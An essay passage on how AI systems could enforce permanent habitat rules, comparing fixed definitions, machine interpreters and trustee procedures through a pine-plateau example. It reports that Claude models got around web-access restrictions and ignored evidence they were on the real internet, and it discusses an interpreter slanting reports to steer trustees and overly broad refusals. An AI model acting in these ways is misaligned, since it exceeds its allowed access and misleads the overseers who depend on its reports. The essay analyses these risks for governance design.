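Interest groups are most likely to capture the definition when it is first written, because whoever is most powerful at that point, say in 2030, can write permanent exemptions into it. A company can't change the text later, but it can try to change the facts that the AI relies on. For example, it might pay for a study that classifies the oaks in a protected forest as a garden variety.

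Another way to protect a fixed rule is to prevent cases it can't handle. Finnveden and colleagues consider an institution that halts technological progress and all other change in civilisation to prevent drift. The equivalent for a habitat rule would be to hold the climate steady, perhaps by removing carbon dioxide from the air or reflecting some sunlight back into space. If that restored the winters of 2030, pine seeds could germinate on the plateau again.

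Preserving the wording of a statute is a weak reason to limit warming, though there are good ones. Reserves with different baseline years would need different climates, and everyone else would have to live with whichever one the enforcer chose. Reflecting sunlight would leave the extra carbon dioxide in the air, where it affects plants directly, and much of the suppressed warming would return quickly if the reflection stopped. A steady climate also wouldn't keep an ecosystem from changing. Fires, sheep and rabbits did the most to transform the plains of New Zealand's Mackenzie District.

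### A stored purpose with a machine interpreter

Under this design, engineers in 2130 start up a copy of the AI that interviewed the assembly a century earlier, and someone briefs it on what has happened since. If the founders mainly wanted a living forest to walk in, the AI would keep the oaks and refuse the quarry. If they mainly wanted the hill pine to survive, it would concentrate on the northern hills, and might allow the quarry if the company paid to protect enough land there.

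Either answer is more sensible than the result of applying the statute literally. But the founders probably included people of both kinds, since the statute needed broad support. Even a perfect record of what each founder wanted wouldn't determine how to weigh their wishes. They may never have agreed on that, in which case the interpreter would be making a new decision in their name.

A fresh copy has no century of experience that could have changed its values. It does have to learn about that century before it can judge the case, though, and what it learns could change how it understands its purpose. Finnveden and colleagues suggest three signs that a better-informed copy may have drifted:

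- Its judgement clearly contradicts the original values.
- A less-informed copy, given an accurate summary, is confident that the better-informed one has broken a rule it never wanted broken.
- Its judgement depends on something that should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

The test for irrelevant influences would be very useful on the plateau. Engineers could tell 50 copies of the AI about the dying pines first and another 50 about the thriving oaks first. If the two groups disagreed, the stored purpose probably wouldn't be enough to decide the case.

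The less-informed copy is a more doubtful safeguard, because it could mistake a correction for drift and block it. In the example of the machine of 1920, a copy that knew only Clements's theory would learn that a later copy now let fires burn in the protected forest, and would be confident that something had gone badly wrong. But the later copy might have learned that some forests need fire. Finnveden and colleagues recognise that it is hard to distinguish drift from an appropriate response to new facts, and say that the answer depends on the goal.

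They also propose taking a majority vote among many copies, which works well against random errors. If each copy independently has a 60% chance of interpreting the purpose correctly, a majority of 101 copies will be right about 98% of the time. But if an outdated concept reduces each copy's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. Voting makes the verdict more consistent in both cases, so consistency is poor evidence that the verdict is right.

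When the copies can't agree, a cautious institution could choose an option that is imperfect but clearly not catastrophic. That works for the quarry, because the AI can refuse now and the company can apply again later. It may not work for the pines, because if the AI waits too long to decide whether to move seed north, there will be none left.

The easiest way to take control of this design is through the briefing. A copy from 2030 has no other information about the following century, so a company that wrote the briefing could describe the oaks as a weed infestation. Giving several copies different briefings and having them question one another would help, unless the company also controlled the evidence behind every briefing.

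For complex goals, Finnveden and colleagues tentatively favour a central interpreter that other AI systems consult, so that different parts of the institution don't develop conflicting readings. They acknowledge that this creates a single point of failure and suggest using several interpreters that settle their disagreements first. These interpreters would still be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to open quarries in every reserve.

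All of this assumes that the interpreter tries to follow its purpose, and current AI systems don't always stay within their limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models worked around restrictions on real websites. Some reached data that required an access token or a fee, and some used link-shortening services to get around limits on their web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs affected, so the cases don't show how often this happens.

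In an assessment of more serious cybersecurity incidents published in September, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was working on the real internet. An enforcer with a similar fault might keep replanting pines and explain away evidence that winters had become too mild for them.

Finnveden and colleagues would answer that a patient institution could do much better than today's developers, because it would need only human-level AI and could test it for as long as necessary. That is plausible, but nobody has built such an interpreter yet. Until someone does, it would be reckless to let a machine make the final decision about a permanent rule's purpose.

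### Named procedures

Finnveden and colleagues think it may be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Definition by delegated judgement applies this idea to a habitat. Trustees define the protected forest, and the AI enforces their latest valid decision and stops anyone from changing the rule in any other way.

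In 2130, the AI would ask the trustees what to do about the oaks and stop the wardens from pulling any out until the trustees decided. The trustees could accept the oaks and send pine seed north, or tell the wardens to maintain a small stand of pines by hand. They could also vote to allow the quarry, and the AI would have to respect that vote unless the founders had barred the trustees from lifting the ban on mining. A rule that leaves judgement to trustees therefore forbids destruction only if they cannot change some part of it.

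Under this design, the drift is mostly in people's values. Trustees who grew up among oaks will probably value them more than the founders did, which may be a loss of memory or a reasonable change of mind. The AI can't correct this shift without overruling the people it is supposed to obey. But the trustees would depend on the AI for most of what they knew about the plateau, so it could steer them by slanting its reports while obeying every vote. They would therefore need some surveys from people or systems that the AI didn't control.

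A company could try to control the trustees by influencing who is appointed. Suppose there are nine trustees with 18-year terms, and one seat opens every two years. A government that favoured the quarry would need at least eight years to appoint a majority. If the rule also required two votes ten years apart to reduce protection, the government would need at least 18 years, and voters might well remove it first. The same delay would be harmful for decisions about moving pine seed, so the trustees should be able to extend protection with a single vote.

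Over several centuries, political concepts can become unclear, as ecological ones can. If the country split in two, both successor states might claim the right to appoint the trustees, and their appointees might give the AI opposite orders. The AI would then have to interpret the word "trustee", much as it would have had to interpret "forest" without trustees. The founders could name successor bodies in advance and specify that if none of them exists, the AI should keep enforcing the bans and attempt nothing more ambitious.

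They also wouldn't have to decide everything in 2030. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution can become more stable gradually, as the people behind it become more confident about what they want. After 50 years of experience, the trustees might make the ban on mining permanent and leave the choice of trees open to later generations.

### Planetary limits for AI

At least one researcher has already tried to write ecological limits for AI. *Constraining the Technosphere* (Rogers, 2026), a preprint from May, outlines a system called Biosphere Sentinel that combines strict rules with a named procedure for revising them. The rules come mainly from the planetary boundaries, nine limits on global processes such as climate change, freshwater use and the loss of species. Researchers in Potsdam judged in 2025 that people had exceeded seven of them.

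The AI must refuse to produce anything that would cross a boundary, worsen an existing breach or make irreversible change more likely. A translation layer turns its proposals into formal statements, and a separate program called a solver checks these against the limits. The solver always gives the same result for the same statements, but translation is the hard part. If the translation layer labels the oaks "invasive scrub", the solver could correctly approve clearing them on the basis of that label. Rogers accepts that the translation is untested and presents the system only as a design.

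The strict rules could also forbid too much. Seven boundaries are already exceeded, so almost any new farm makes some breach slightly worse. Rogers calls overly broad refusal a real risk.

Within the strict rules, developers would train the AI to raise a weighted sum of eight scores. One of these, the Trophic Integrity Index, is the closest the proposal comes to defining a healthy ecosystem. It combines the share of plant growth that people harvest or prevent with a measure of how efficiently energy passes from plants to plant-eaters and predators. The preprint gives no formula, baseline or threshold, and Rogers describes the index as a research metric still being validated. An enforcer couldn't apply it yet, but its components suggest how it would perform on the pine plateau.

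| Event on the plateau | People's share of plant growth | Would the index detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Oaks replace pines | Little change | Probably not |
| A rare orchid dies out | No change | Almost certainly not |
| A company opens a quarry | Rises sharply on the site | Yes, if measured there |
| A company replaces the forest with a timber plantation | Rises | Probably |
| Drought halves plant growth while villagers gather the same amount of wood | Doubles, if measured against current growth | Yes, although the villagers have changed nothing |

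The index would flag the quarry but not the change from pines to oaks. It would probably also flag a plantation that met a target for stored carbon, but it would miss the loss of most individual species. The drought example shows that the index also needs a baseline. Measuring the harvest against average growth over the past 11,700 years or so, as the planetary boundary does, would remove that false alarm but bring back a historical reference state.

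A bigger weakness of a global index is its scale. If the 20 km wide plateau is also 20 km long, it covers about 0.0003% of the world's ice-free land. A company could destroy all of it without noticeably changing the index. To protect the plateau, the drafters would need to give it its own threshold, boundary and baseline.

The weights create another loophole. The index has a weight of 0.05 and biodiversity has 0.24. If all the scores run from 0 to 1, a rise of 0.21 in the biodiversity score would make up for a fall in the index from 1 to 0. Red List assessors avoid combined scores for this reason. The low weight is a sensible precaution for an unproven metric, but it means the index would protect very little by itself.

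Any change to the strict rules requires a review by three collaborators, and nobody may relax a rule alone. On the website that carries *Adding Biosphere Protection to AI* (2026), Rogers names Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT as collaborators on the rules. If AI systems serve as the reviewers, the companies that train them could change how they vote. A legislature could keep the strict rules and the solver, but it would need to give the power to revise the rules to a body the public could hold to account.
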